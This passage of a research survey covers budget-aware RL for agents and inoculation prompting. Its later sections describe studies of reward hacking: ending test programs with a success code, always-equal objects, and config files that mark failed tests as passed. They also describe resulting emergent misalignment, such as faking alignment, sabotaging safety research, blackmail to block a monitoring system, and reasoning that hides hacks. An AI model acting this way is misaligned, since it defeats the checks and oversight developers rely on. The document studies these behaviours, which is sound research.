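L1 combines a sentence in the prompt with a reward, and experiments on other models suggest that the sentence has little effect on its own. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, competition problems with a token budget in the prompt. The model often used far more tokens than the prompt allowed, without a matching gain in accuracy.

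They then ran a small RL experiment on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt stated a budget, such as 300 tokens plus or minus 100, and the reward now depended on staying within it. After this training, the length of the reasoning followed the budget much more closely. In one printed solution, the model remarks that it has stayed within 300 tokens and then checks its sum again. But every model trained with a budget was less accurate than the unconstrained one, and the size of the trade-off depended on the reward formula.

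This agrees with what Lamb and colleagues found for agents: a stated budget needs a reward behind it.

Stated prices for tool calls have a similar problem. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models a web search tool, 500 questions and a total budget of $10,000. At $50 per call, for example, that budget covers 200 searches, or two for every five questions. The prompt stated the price of a call and the numbers of questions answered and calls made so far. One version also gave the number of calls remaining.

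When the prompt stated how many calls remained, most of the models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Two others, from the Llama and Mistral families, hardly reacted to the price. When the models had to work out the remainder themselves, none of them controlled their searches. They apparently either didn't do the easy arithmetic or didn't act on the result. For example, after 60 calls at $50, $7,000 is left, which pays for 140 more.

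The tests also had no consequences for overspending, since the researchers recorded how many calls each model made but didn't stop it at the limit. The results therefore show how models respond when told a price, but not whether they can learn to respect it.

The questions the models chose to search on also matched only weakly with those where searching helped most, and the match got worse as the budget grew. The coding agent that Ding and colleagues trained had similar difficulty judging where a test would help.

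### Taking away the supporting prompts

Sun and colleagues wanted an agent that could handle any search limit without a reminder at each step. Their method, AnySearch (September 2026), gives the agent a lot of help at first and then removes most of it.

The first phase lasts 100 training steps. Before each round of reasoning, the agent sees a line showing how many searches it has left, how many it has used and the limit. The prompt also instructs it to consider whether it has enough information and whether another search is worth the budget. The limit starts at five searches and falls to one, with 20 steps at each level.

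Phase two lasts 400 steps and removes the running display and the reasoning questions. The prompt now gives only the starting total and the rule that each search uses one unit. Each episode's total is between one and five, and the totals at which the agent is least accurate come up more often. In practice, the total was one in nearly 30% of episodes and five in about 12%.

The reward is mostly for correct answers, with a bonus for searches saved. For a correct answer the bonus is

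$$\gamma \cdot \frac{B - u}{B} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{u - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\right),$$

where $B$ is the total, $u$ the number of searches used, and $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ the fewest and most searches among the correct attempts at that question. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.3 times the share of attempts that were correct, so there is less pressure to save on hard questions.

Suppose the limit is five searches, and four out of five attempts are correct, using one, two, two and four searches. Then $\gamma$ is 0.24. The correct attempt with one search gets a bonus of 0.192, those with two get 0.096 each, and the one with four gets nothing, even though all four stayed within the limit.

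As in L1's maximum version, the agent trains with a stated limit and an undisclosed penalty for usage below it. The phase-one prompt includes an instruction to answer accurately "while efficiently using your search budget". Phase two, which makes up four fifths of the training, drops these words from the prompt but keeps the bonus for saving searches.

The bonus led the agent to search less. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that combine two or more facts, the Qwen3-4B agent made about 1.10 searches per question with a limit of five, compared with about 1.54 for the same agent trained without the bonus. These averages come from dividing the accuracy that Sun and colleagues report by their figure for correct answers per search. Both agents read the same prompt at test time, so the difference comes from the reward.

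Saving searches did not reduce accuracy here. Accuracy was 37.5% with the bonus and 34.8% without it. The agent trained with the bonus missed 77 questions that the other answered correctly, and it had searches left in only 41 of those cases. It correctly answered 417 questions that the other missed.

#### Limits the agent had not seen

Sun and colleagues also tested total budgets of six to eight searches, more than any used in training. Accuracy on Bamboogle rose from about 40% with five searches to 42% with eight, and they conclude that the agent had learned to use searches in proportion to its budget. This is weak evidence, because Bamboogle has 125 questions and the gain amounts to two or three of them.

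The agent also uses few of the searches it is allowed. On HotpotQA, with a limit of six, the Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged about 1.12 searches per question. Search-R1, an agent trained without a budget reward, averaged 1.77 under the same limit. The results show that an unfamiliar number doesn't disrupt the agent, which is useful, but on most questions the agent doesn't come near the limit.

#### Which prompts were removed

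To find out whether removing the help mid-training mattered, Sun and colleagues trained another agent with the display and reasoning questions present for all 500 steps, then removed them for the test. This agent lost accuracy, particularly at low limits. The agent that had trained for 400 steps without the help did better, and restoring the help at test time did not improve its performance. Developers can therefore remove supporting prompts if they continue training for a while without them.

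This is not evidence that the agent is frugal without being told to be, because the total stays in the prompt throughout both phases and in the tests. The agent that lost its help only at the end shows that an agent can come to depend on information that was present until the last step of training. The stated total was also present until then, so an agent trained with it may depend on it too.

If the prompt didn't state the total, the agent might search too much or too little. Too little seems somewhat more likely, because each extra search reduced the hidden bonus at every limit used in training. This would be easy to test by deleting the sentence that states the total, because the agent is already trained.

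### Effort settings

Many developers offer a few levels of effort because they don't want users to choose a number of tokens or searches. Two systems from November 2026 train a single model to work at several levels by reducing the penalty for using resources, or allowing more of them, when the setting is higher.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes to answer questions with web search, page retrieval, code and local files. In 40% of training attempts the prompt carried a "low" effort tag, in another 40% a "high" tag, and in the remaining 20% no tag. Before training, a separate model estimated how many calls each task needs. For a correct answer that finds all the evidence, without repeated calls, the reward is

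$$R = 1 + 0.5\,\tanh\!\left(\gamma\left(1 - \frac{u}{B_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right),$$

where $u$ is the number of calls, $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the estimate, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The steepness $\gamma$ is greatest with the low tag, smallest with the high tag, and 1 without a tag. With no tag, one call more than an estimate of three lowers the reward from 1 to 0.84. One call more than an estimate of ten lowers it only to 0.95. Repeated calls count twice, and missing evidence adds to the cost, so that the model can't save calls by simply giving up.

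The model is not shown the estimate or the price, only a tag indicating whether calls are relatively expensive or cheap. This framing therefore gives the model less information than a stated budget but more than an unexplained deduction.

Ye and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on the 9B model, using GAIA, a test of 165 questions that often need many tool calls:

| 9B model | Prompt in the test | Correct (%) | Calls per question |
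|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No tag | 40.2 | 8.26 |
| | Call budget stated | 35.4 | 8.50 |
| | Low effort | 37.0 | 7.01 |
| | High effort | 40.6 | 7.77 |
| After training | Low effort | 39.8 | 3.42 |
| | No tag | 39.8 | 4.29 |
| | High effort | 43.8 | 4.44 |
| After training with one price for all tags | Low effort | 39.2 | 4.07 |
| | High effort | 40.6 | 4.91 |

Stating a call budget to the untrained model did not reduce its calls, which agrees with the results on stated prices. The vaguer low-effort tag, however, reduced them by 1.25 per question.

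#### When the tag is missing

CARE-PO is the only system in this section that was tested without a budget tag in the prompt. In that test, the trained model made 4.29 calls, about half as many as before training, so the reduction did not depend on the tag.

This makes more sense given that the researchers also penalized calls in untagged training attempts, where the penalty was an unexplained deduction, like a hidden cap. The result doesn't show what would happen if every training prompt had carried a tag. It supports including untagged prompts in training, with whatever penalty the model's default behavior should reflect.

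#### The tag and the price

Ye and colleagues also trained a model with the same penalty for every tag. This isolates the effect of the wording, at least within one model, because the reward gave the model no reason to treat the tags differently. The model still made 0.84 more calls with the high tag than with the low one. The difference was 0.76 before training and 1.02 after training with different penalties.

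So most of the gap between the 9B model's two settings seems to come from how it already interpreted "low" and "high". The penalty mainly reduced the number of calls at both settings. The differences are small, though, and call counts in the main results varied by up to 0.3 between runs. The penalty may matter more in other models. The 4B model made 2.59 more calls with the high tag than with the low one, but no run at that size used a single penalty, so we can't make the same comparison.

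Much of what the training removed was also waste. Before training, 15.6% of the 9B model's attempts ran to the maximum of 20 calls, almost always ending in a wrong answer. After training, only 1.4% of low-effort attempts did, and this drop accounts for over half of the total saving. Another model classified 58% of the removed calls as repeats and 21% as necessary.

Losing necessary calls hurt accuracy on simpler questions. On four sets of mostly two-step questions, the low setting cut the 9B model's calls to 23% of their original number, and its accuracy fell on all four. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it dropped from 75.8% to 63.2%. The model had few wasteful calls to cut on most of these questions.

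#### A rollout cap the model can see

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same idea at a much larger scale. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and its RL run generated over 100 million attempts. For each attempt, the model receives an effort setting as input, and this setting determines the rollout budget. An attempt that exhausts its budget ends and gets no reward for correctness. A linear length penalty also favours shorter responses among equally correct ones.

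This is close to the rollout cap that Zavidnyi and colleagues studied, except that the cap varies and the model can see a signal of its size. Their capped models stopped benefiting from extra tokens soon after the cap, whereas RL extended the range of effort over which Beam improved. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Beam was still improving at an effort of 512. At that setting, it solved 35% of tasks when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end of training.

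Beam differs from those small models in too many ways to attribute its different result to the visible budget, though that explanation is plausible. Its budgets at high effort may simply have been large enough to preserve long reasoning.

Beam may also help explain why the explicit penalties in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* led to collapse. Beam's training also penalizes failed attempts for their length, yet the model's typical response length stayed fairly stable between changes in the mix of tasks. One likely reason is that Reflection AI removed tasks on which all or nearly all attempts failed, where such a penalty most strongly encourages the model to give up.

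Neither the published effort curves nor the regular benchmark tests during training show how long Beam would think if nobody specified an effort. The curves cover only requested levels, and the tests all used an effort of 512. This gap might never matter in a commercial product, because the surrounding software can always insert a default. It matters more for an open-weight model, which anyone can run with whatever prompt they like.

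### Running out of room that was still there

A model that adjusts its work to the resources it has left can misjudge them. In 2025 the coding company Cognition rebuilt its software agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and described the work in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*. The model seemed to keep track of its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, but it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. As a result, it sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it still had plenty of room.

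Cognition tried adding reminders to the prompt and found that it had to repeat them at both the beginning and the end. It also switched to a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The usable space was no larger than before, but the model stopped rushing. Its behaviour apparently depended on its estimate of the available space rather than the actual amount.

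This is the opposite of the mistake models made with stated search prices, where they kept spending after the money had run out. It's also what one might expect from a model that had learned to finish early under visible limits and then misread the limit, but the training cause is unknown. The habit could have come from rewards under a limited context, or from imitating text in which people or agents wrap up because they are running out of space. Cognition observed the behavior while building a product, without a controlled comparison, and couldn't determine the cause because it had no access to the model's training.

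## Training brevity and other traits while asking for them

Researchers have rarely removed the stated budget to see which habits remain, but two teams ran that kind of test on other traits, including brevity, in the October 2025 papers that introduced inoculation prompting.

### Spanish answers in capital letters

Tan and colleagues built their Spanish experiment from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. GPT-4o translated the worked solutions into capitalized Spanish, and the researchers discarded any that a judge model scored below 90 out of 100 for correctness. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the remaining solutions, either with no request in the prompt or with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message). The system prompt was either "You always speak in Spanish" or "You always capitalize your responses". They then tested the models on 100 general chat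 questions, with no request in the prompt.

The model trained without a request showed both traits on the chat questions. Requesting a trait during training almost eliminated that trait from the test answers and left the other mostly intact, though requesting Spanish also made the model use capitals less often, which Tan and colleagues couldn't explain.

They repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it with two system prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed one trait without the other.

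| Request during training | System prompt in the test | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1 | 3 |
| | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2 | 0 |
| For Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35 | 4 |
| | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75 | 0 |
| For capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0 | 100 |
| | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0 | 96 |

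The request for capitals worked almost perfectly. The request for Spanish worked less well. Under the plain test prompt, 61% of answers fall in neither column, so they had either both traits or neither. Adding "Be concise" more than doubled the share of capitalized English, although those words mention neither language nor capitals. This makes it harder to measure restraint under prompts that don't mention cost, because there are many such prompts and they may not all give the same result.

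Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of Spanish and French answers. With no language instruction in the training prompts, the model later answered about 60% of chat questions in Spanish and 40% in French. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French. This result is less surprising, since a test prompt without the line looks like the French half of the training data. Similarly, a search agent that reads about prices only in episodes where it is charged would probably treat searches as free when the prompt doesn't mention a price.

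### Brief and playful

The other paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. It mostly covers faults, such as code written to pass only the visible tests. In an appendix, the researchers tried harmless traits, aiming for the model to learn playfulness but not brevity.

They split 3,372 user requests in half, for training and testing. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training responses, and the researchers then fine-tuned the same model on them. They changed only the line at the end of each request:

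| Stage | Line at the end of the request |
|---|---|
| Writing the training responses | "Write a playful and brief response." (adjectives in random order) |
| Training without inoculation | "Write a response." |
| Training with inoculation | "Write a brief response." |
| Testing both models | "Write a response." |

Training without inoculation, which is ordinary context distillation, made the model both playful and brief. The inoculated model became almost as playful but hardly any briefer. GPT-4.1 mini rated every response from 0 to 100 for each trait, and Wichers and colleagues show the averages in a bar chart without listing the numbers.

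Both models learned from identical responses, so the difference came from one word in the training prompt. If a developer wants lasting brevity, asking for it during training could undo much of the training's effect.

The brevity scores also show what the researchers call overinoculation. When the untrained model was told only to be brief, its responses were briefer than the training responses, which also had to be playful. Training under "Write a brief response" therefore taught it to be less brief, and this seems to have carried over to the neutral prompt.

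Inoculation failed for another pair of traits, where the researchers wanted the model to learn empathy but not playfulness. Training with the instruction "Write a playful response" kept the model from becoming playful, but also from becoming empathetic. Playful responses tend to be empathetic anyway, so the instruction had already brought out much of the empathy that training was meant to teach.

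### Less error to correct

Both teams explain these results in much the same way:

1. The instruction makes the untrained model produce the trait.
2. The training responses are then close to what the model would have written anyway, so training has less error to correct.
3. Training makes smaller changes to the weights that govern the trait.
4. The model uses the same weights when the instruction is missing, so its behaviour there changes less too.

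To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before SFT a model starts a maths answer in Spanish with probability 0.02, or 0.95 if the prompt asks for Spanish. SFT measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the training text, so the error is about 3.9 without the request and 0.05 with it. Asking for Spanish doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the model has just as much to learn about writing in capitals.

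Wichers and colleagues turn this into a simple formula. Let $b$ be the level of a trait before training under a neutral prompt, $e$ the level before training when the prompt contains the instruction, and $t$ the level in the training responses. The gap between $e$ and $b$ reflects the instruction's elicitation strength, or how strongly it already brings out the trait. If training with the instruction brings the model all the way to $t$, the level afterwards under the neutral prompt is

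$$a = b + k\,(t - e).$$

The factor $k$ measures how much of a change under one prompt carries over to the other. If $k$ is 1, the change is equally large with and without the instruction, and if $k$ is 0, none of it carries over.

This example applies the formula to searches, using invented numbers. The untrained agent makes 4 searches per question under a neutral prompt, and the training responses average 2.

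| Instruction during training | Searches before training, with the instruction | Change needed in training | Searches afterwards, without the instruction ($k=1$) | The same with $k=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer in English" | 4.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| "Use few searches" | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| "Use as few searches as you possibly can" | 1.0 | +1.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| "Search thoroughly" | 5.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

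With full carry-over, the agent keeps all of the restraint when trained with an irrelevant instruction and a quarter of it when trained with "Use few searches." The harshest instruction causes overinoculation. The agent has to learn to search more than the instruction implies, and ends up searching more than it did before training. Training with "Search thoroughly" makes it more frugal than training without any instruction, because the agent has to overcome the instruction to match the frugal responses.

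Wichers and colleagues also saw this last pattern, which they call negative inoculation. It affected empathy in their brevity experiment, and it affected brevity when they trained on empathetic and playful responses while asking for playfulness.

To measure $k$, they used two sets of training responses, two instructions for each set, and eight traits: brevity, confidence, empathy, enthusiasm, optimism, playfulness, pragmatism and skepticism. Across the 32 combinations, $k$ was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for the largest changes. This supports the formula well, at least between prompts that differ by a single adjective. However, the value of $k$ depends on the scale used to rate the trait, and one model gave all the ratings.

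#### Evidence for the explanation

Tan and colleagues tested whether it matters that the instruction brings out the trait, by creating the association themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers only. With "You are a helpful assistant" in these prompts, the German spread, and the model spoke it even as Bob. With "You are Alice", Bob went on speaking Spanish. When the researchers skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" no longer stopped the German from spreading. So the same words worked only if the model already connected them with German. (A version that linked Alice to capital letters had a weaker effect.)

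A placebo test supports the same conclusion. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly more broadly. An instruction describing code with subtle errors greatly reduced this effect, but a similarly worded instruction with no mention of errors did not.

Some results fit less well. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls. The share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Training prompts about loving owls and about hating owls both prevented the rise, but one about loving birds didn't. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give the word "owl" more prominence, whatever the attitude towards owls. If cost penalties worked like this, a training prompt that told an agent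 not to worry about its search budget might weaken the habit of searching sparingly as much as a prompt that asked for it.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) also rules out one simple explanation of the mechanism, that an instruction acts like a fixed push to the model's internal activations at every layer. Adding such a push during training didn't reproduce the gradients (the directions in which training changes a model) that inoculation prompts produce.

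### Predicting which instructions work

If the explanation is right, developers can choose an instruction without training anything, by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that elicits the trait most strongly. Wichers and colleagues checked this in four settings by comparing how strongly each instruction elicited the trait with how well the instruction performed after training.

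| Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |

At a correlation of 0.57, elicitation strength accounts for about a third of the variation between instructions. Even this may overstate how useful the method is, because the comparison included neutral and irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English". These neither bring out the trait nor inoculate against it, so they raise the correlation without helping a developer choose between two relevant instructions.

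One exception was Mixtral, where an example of cheating code brought out no cheating before training but worked well as an inoculation. Another was a fifth setting, the coding task with the Qwen 2 base model, where none of the instructions brought out cheating but all of them reduced it after training. Wichers and colleagues attribute this to the base model's poor ability to follow instructions, which explains why it didn't cheat but not why the inoculation worked.

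Small changes in wording also had large effects. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". For the restaurant reviews, stating that reviews with the ambiance tag had higher sentiment worked better than instructing the model to rate them higher. The difference between stating a price for searches and telling the agent to search less is similar, though nobody has compared those two in this way.

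### Less agreement, but no correction

The experiment on sycophancy shows that removing an unwanted trait doesn't necessarily restore the behaviour a developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model praised the user before solving the problem. The model learned to confirm the user's answer even when it was wrong. Most instructions that presented the user as correct reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the trained task.

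They counted how often the model confirmed a user's wrong answer and, separately, how often it solved a problem when the user hadn't proposed an answer. Neither count shows whether the model corrected users who were wrong.

In 2026, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* measured this on a version of the task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts. The researchers tested 16 inoculation prompts in each of two positions, with four random seeds. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement the most, by an average of 20.9 percentage points and by as much as 55.3 for one prompt. But in every condition, the model genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses. Instead, it refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided taking a position, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong answer or reasoning. Elicitation strength only weakly predicted which prompts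 reduced agreement.

This makes sense if inoculation only limits what a model learns. The training data never showed the model correcting anyone, so keeping it from learning to agree couldn't teach it to correct people.

Sycophancy also has several parts, and an instruction may affect only one of them. When Wichers and colleagues asked a model to praise users during training, it praised them less afterward but still agreed with their wrong answers.

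### Would a budget instruction do the same?

Applied to cost penalties, the argument has four premises. A budget instruction already makes the untrained model economical. Training under that instruction therefore has less to correct, so it changes the model less. This smaller change carries over to prompts without the instruction. Finally, what holds for style under SFT also holds for resource use under cost penalties. If all four are true, then when the prompt doesn't mention a budget, an agent trained with a budget in its prompt should be less economical than one trained with the same penalty but no explanation of it.

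#### Whether the instruction produces economy

The first premise looks weak for exact budgets, since stating a token or call budget had little effect on the untrained Qwen models. Ye and colleagues' "low effort" tag had somewhat more effect. Vague requests may therefore inoculate against economy more than precise ones, because untrained models respond to them more.

Weak elicitation also occurs with prompts that don't involve budgets. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour in its experiments on emergent misalignment, perhaps because the untrained model refused. The researchers had to generate ten rephrasings of one prompt and choose the most effective one, which asked the model to play a villainous advisor.

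We can use Zavidnyi and colleagues' results to roughly check the formula for answer length. Telling the untrained Qwen it had a 4k-token budget reduced its average answer from 27.3k tokens to 23.4k, and training it with a 4k cap but no stated budget reduced the average to 5.0k. Suppose that models trained with the budget stated also average about 5.0k when it is stated. If the formula applies to percentage changes, they should average 27.3 × 5.0 / 23.4, or about 5.8k, when it isn't stated. The measured average was 5.6k.

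This agreement is suggestive, but it depends on the scale used. If the formula applies to token counts instead, it predicts 8.9k, and the theory doesn't specify which scale is right. Either way, the statement had little effect before training, and training with it left nearly all of the brevity in place.

#### Whether training has less to correct

In SFT, the training responses set a fixed target and the error disappears as the model reaches it, but RL with a cost penalty has no fixed target. An agent that already searches little because of its instructions will still learn to search less if its correct attempts with the fewest searches get more reward than the others. This pressure ends only when the attempts no longer differ in how many searches they use, or when dropping another search would reduce the reward for accuracy by more than it reduces the penalty. An instruction can still reduce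 the pressure by making the attempts more alike, but the comparison with SFT is loose. Both October papers used only SFT and left RL to later work, some of which has since tested related prompt changes.

The instruction may also lose its effect during training. A commenter on the joint announcement reasoned that when a response goes against its instruction, training pushes the model partly towards the behaviour shown, partly towards ignoring that instruction, and partly towards ignoring instructions in general. Wichers and colleagues found some evidence for the last effect. A model they trained on harmless Reddit replies, with prompts that asked for very mean ones, became worse at following instructions, although a similar test with code showed no effect. An agent trained on responses that exceed their stated budget might likewise learn to ignore budgets, and stating the budget would then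 no longer inoculate it.

The papers differ on how much of the training data must match the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that a general instruction to be malicious gave little protection when it described only half the training examples. Wichers and colleagues asked for cheating code throughout a dataset in which half the solutions were honest, and all three instructions they tried worked on the Qwen 2 base model. They also found preliminary evidence that inoculation weakens with longer training, perhaps because training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. This could matter for RL runs with cost penalties, which often last hundreds of steps.

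#### Whether the change carries over

The measured values of $k$ near 1 come from prompts that were almost identical. A budget prompt with a running count of searches differs much more from a silent one, so $k$ could be well below 1. A low $k$ would also leave less restraint in the silent setting, even if the instruction had no elicitation strength, as the last column of the invented table shows.

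The practical consequences would differ, though, because inoculation is supposed to weaken one trait and spare the rest, whereas a low $k$ weakens everything the model learned under that prompt, including any skill at choosing good searches. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found that fixed prompts irrelevant to a trait can also suppress it, so part of the effect in these experiments may come from the change of prompt alone.

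The same work describes another case in which developers could mistake a lack of learning for inoculation. If an instruction already produces everything in the training responses, wanted and unwanted, the model has almost nothing left to learn. A budget prompt that already led an agent to make the right searches and skip the rest would look like a very effective inoculation, even though the training had done nothing.

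#### Whether brevity resembles restraint

In Wichers and colleagues' experiment, a judge could see brevity in the finished response. Models can write short chat replies on request, so the instruction could elicit much of that brevity. Solving a competition problem in 4,000 tokens is partly a skill, one that Zavidnyi and colleagues' capped model had learned and the untrained Qwen mostly lacked. An instruction can't elicit a skill the model doesn't have, so stating a budget shouldn't stop training from teaching it. When the statement is removed, the model might lose its preference for short answers but keep its ability to solve problems in few tokens.

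Economy may also consist of separate traits, as sycophancy does. Wu and colleagues' training shortened a model's responses but did not reduce the number of steps it took with tools. A request for brevity could therefore inoculate against short answers without affecting how many searches the model runs, much as the request for praise affected praise but not agreement.

Even if a budget instruction did prevent restraint from lasting, the agent might not go back to searching well. It could make three searches where it used to make one and still choose poor queries or ignore what it finds. A test of framing therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as the number of searches the agent makes when the prompt doesn't mention a budget. Counting searches alone would miss this problem, just as counting agreement missed the models that stopped agreeing but never corrected anyone.

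## Changing the instruction while leaving the reward alone

Both October papers used responses collected before training began. In RL, the model writes its own attempts during training, so an instruction in the prompt can change both which attempts it makes and what it learns from them. Several teams have tested this by changing the instruction while keeping the reward the same. Nearly all of them studied reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for example by making an incorrect program pass its tests. Thrift, unlike hacking, often isn't a fault, but both can earn reward during training whatever instructions the model gets.

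### Forbidding hacks and asking for them

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) chose coding environments with loopholes from those Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. A submission could end the test program with a success code before any test ran, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a settings file that reports failed tests as passed. The researchers described these tricks to the model in advance, either in synthetic training documents or in the prompt, and RL trained it to use them.

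The model showed emergent misalignment along with the hacking. In tests unrelated to the coding tasks, it pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged AI safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

The researchers then varied the last lines of the system prompt while the reward stayed the same:

| Framing | Line added to the prompt | Hacking during training | Misalignment afterwards |
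|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | "do not resort to reward hacks" | Learned later | Higher |
| Permission | "your task is just to make the grading script pass" | Over 99% | 75–90% lower |
| Request | "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" | Over 99% | 75–90% lower |

The request came with a reason, which was that hacking would help the developers understand their environments.

The hacking column matters because a model that had hacked less might well have been less misaligned. The models permitted to hack did so almost every time, so the prompt must have changed what else they learned from hacking.

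Permission did much less to reduce the hacking itself. *Inoculation Adapters* notes that a model trained with permission still hacked in almost half of its attempts when the test prompt told it not to. If thrift works the same way, a developer who only counts searches might conclude that framing makes no difference, even though it has changed something else, such as whether the agent admits skipping a check.

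### What the act means to the model

This result doesn't fit well with the October papers' explanation that an instruction leaves training with less to correct. There was plenty for training to change, and the trained model hacked nearly every time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the prompt changes what a reward hack means. In the text that models learn from, cheating on a test is associated with other kinds of dishonesty, so rewarding a model for cheating strengthens those traits too. If the prompt permits the hack, the same code is just a way of following instructions, and rewarding it doesn't strengthen dishonesty. A prohibition makes the effect worse because the model is then disobeying as well as cheating.

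In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, described two hacks in the prompt, and trained the model five times under each condition. They averaged ten measures of misalignment. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law.

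Models that learned to hack without permission had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that were permitted or asked to hack still reached a hacking rate of about 100%, but their misalignment was close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

Another result in the same paper complicates the explanation. Before RL, Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The models then spoke well of hacking, even when another model argued against it. After RL, they were more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. They should have stayed well behaved if an act's meaning lies in the opinion a model gives of it. At least at this scale, approval in the training documents does not have the same effect as permission in the prompt, and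 a model's stated opinion of an act is a poor guide to what it will learn from doing it.

#### A replication with the opposite tendency

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model once with each of six prompts. The prompts ranged from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned, and included a neutral version and one with no added line. The model learned to hack under all six, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. But on the two tests that showed the most misalignment, misalignment rates were highest with the permissive prompts, which is the opposite of Anthropic's result.

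This evidence is weak because there was only one run per prompt. When a reader asked about it, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

Their models also became misaligned much less consistently than Anthropic's did, and *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking with no severe misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suggest that weaker open models may not connect hacking with immorality as strongly as Claude does. If so, permission to hack had little of that association to remove. The effect of a framing would then depend on what the model already associates with the act, which is hard to guess for an act like using few searches. One model might associate it with efficiency and another with laziness.

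#### Prohibiting what the reward pays for

Developers sometimes forbid a behaviour in the prompt while still rewarding it in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports training four small open models for 500 steps with five prompt framings, which ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. RL produced hacking in all four models. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it, and under them the models' written reasoning often hid the hack or presented it as legitimate. When questioned, one of the models correctly identified the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

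A cost penalty could create the same conflict if the prompt calls for thorough research but the reward drops with each search. The agent might learn to search little and describe the result as thorough. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to check by comparing the agent's report with its search log.

### Writing under one instruction, training under another

In the experiments above, the model wrote its attempts and learned from them under the same prompt. Context distillation, introduced by Askell and colleagues in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), separates the two steps. They gave a model a long prompt of sample conversations with a helpful and honest assistant, then trained it to predict the same text without the prompt. Later work used context distillation to teach models to produce the results of step-by-step reasoning without writing out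 the steps.

The general form needs two prompts for each question $x$. The model writes a response $y$ under a generating prompt $g(x)$, and training then changes the probability of that response under a training prompt $h(x)$:

$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g(x)), \qquad \text{then adjust } \log \pi(y \mid h(x)) \text{ according to the reward of } y.$$

In ordinary RL, $g$ and $h$ are the same. In context distillation, $g$ contains an instruction and $h$ doesn't.

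*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) uses two contrasting prompts. The model writes a response under a prompt that discourages a fault, and is then trained as if it had been answering a prompt more tolerant of that fault. For deception, the first prompt might ask the model to be honest and the second might tell it to lie.

This could help because the first prompt leads to fewer bad responses, so the reward mistakenly reinforces fewer of them. Training pairs any that remain with a prompt that allows them, so the model is never rewarded for disobeying its instructions. It also pairs the good responses with this tolerant prompt, which teaches the model to behave well even when it has permission not to.

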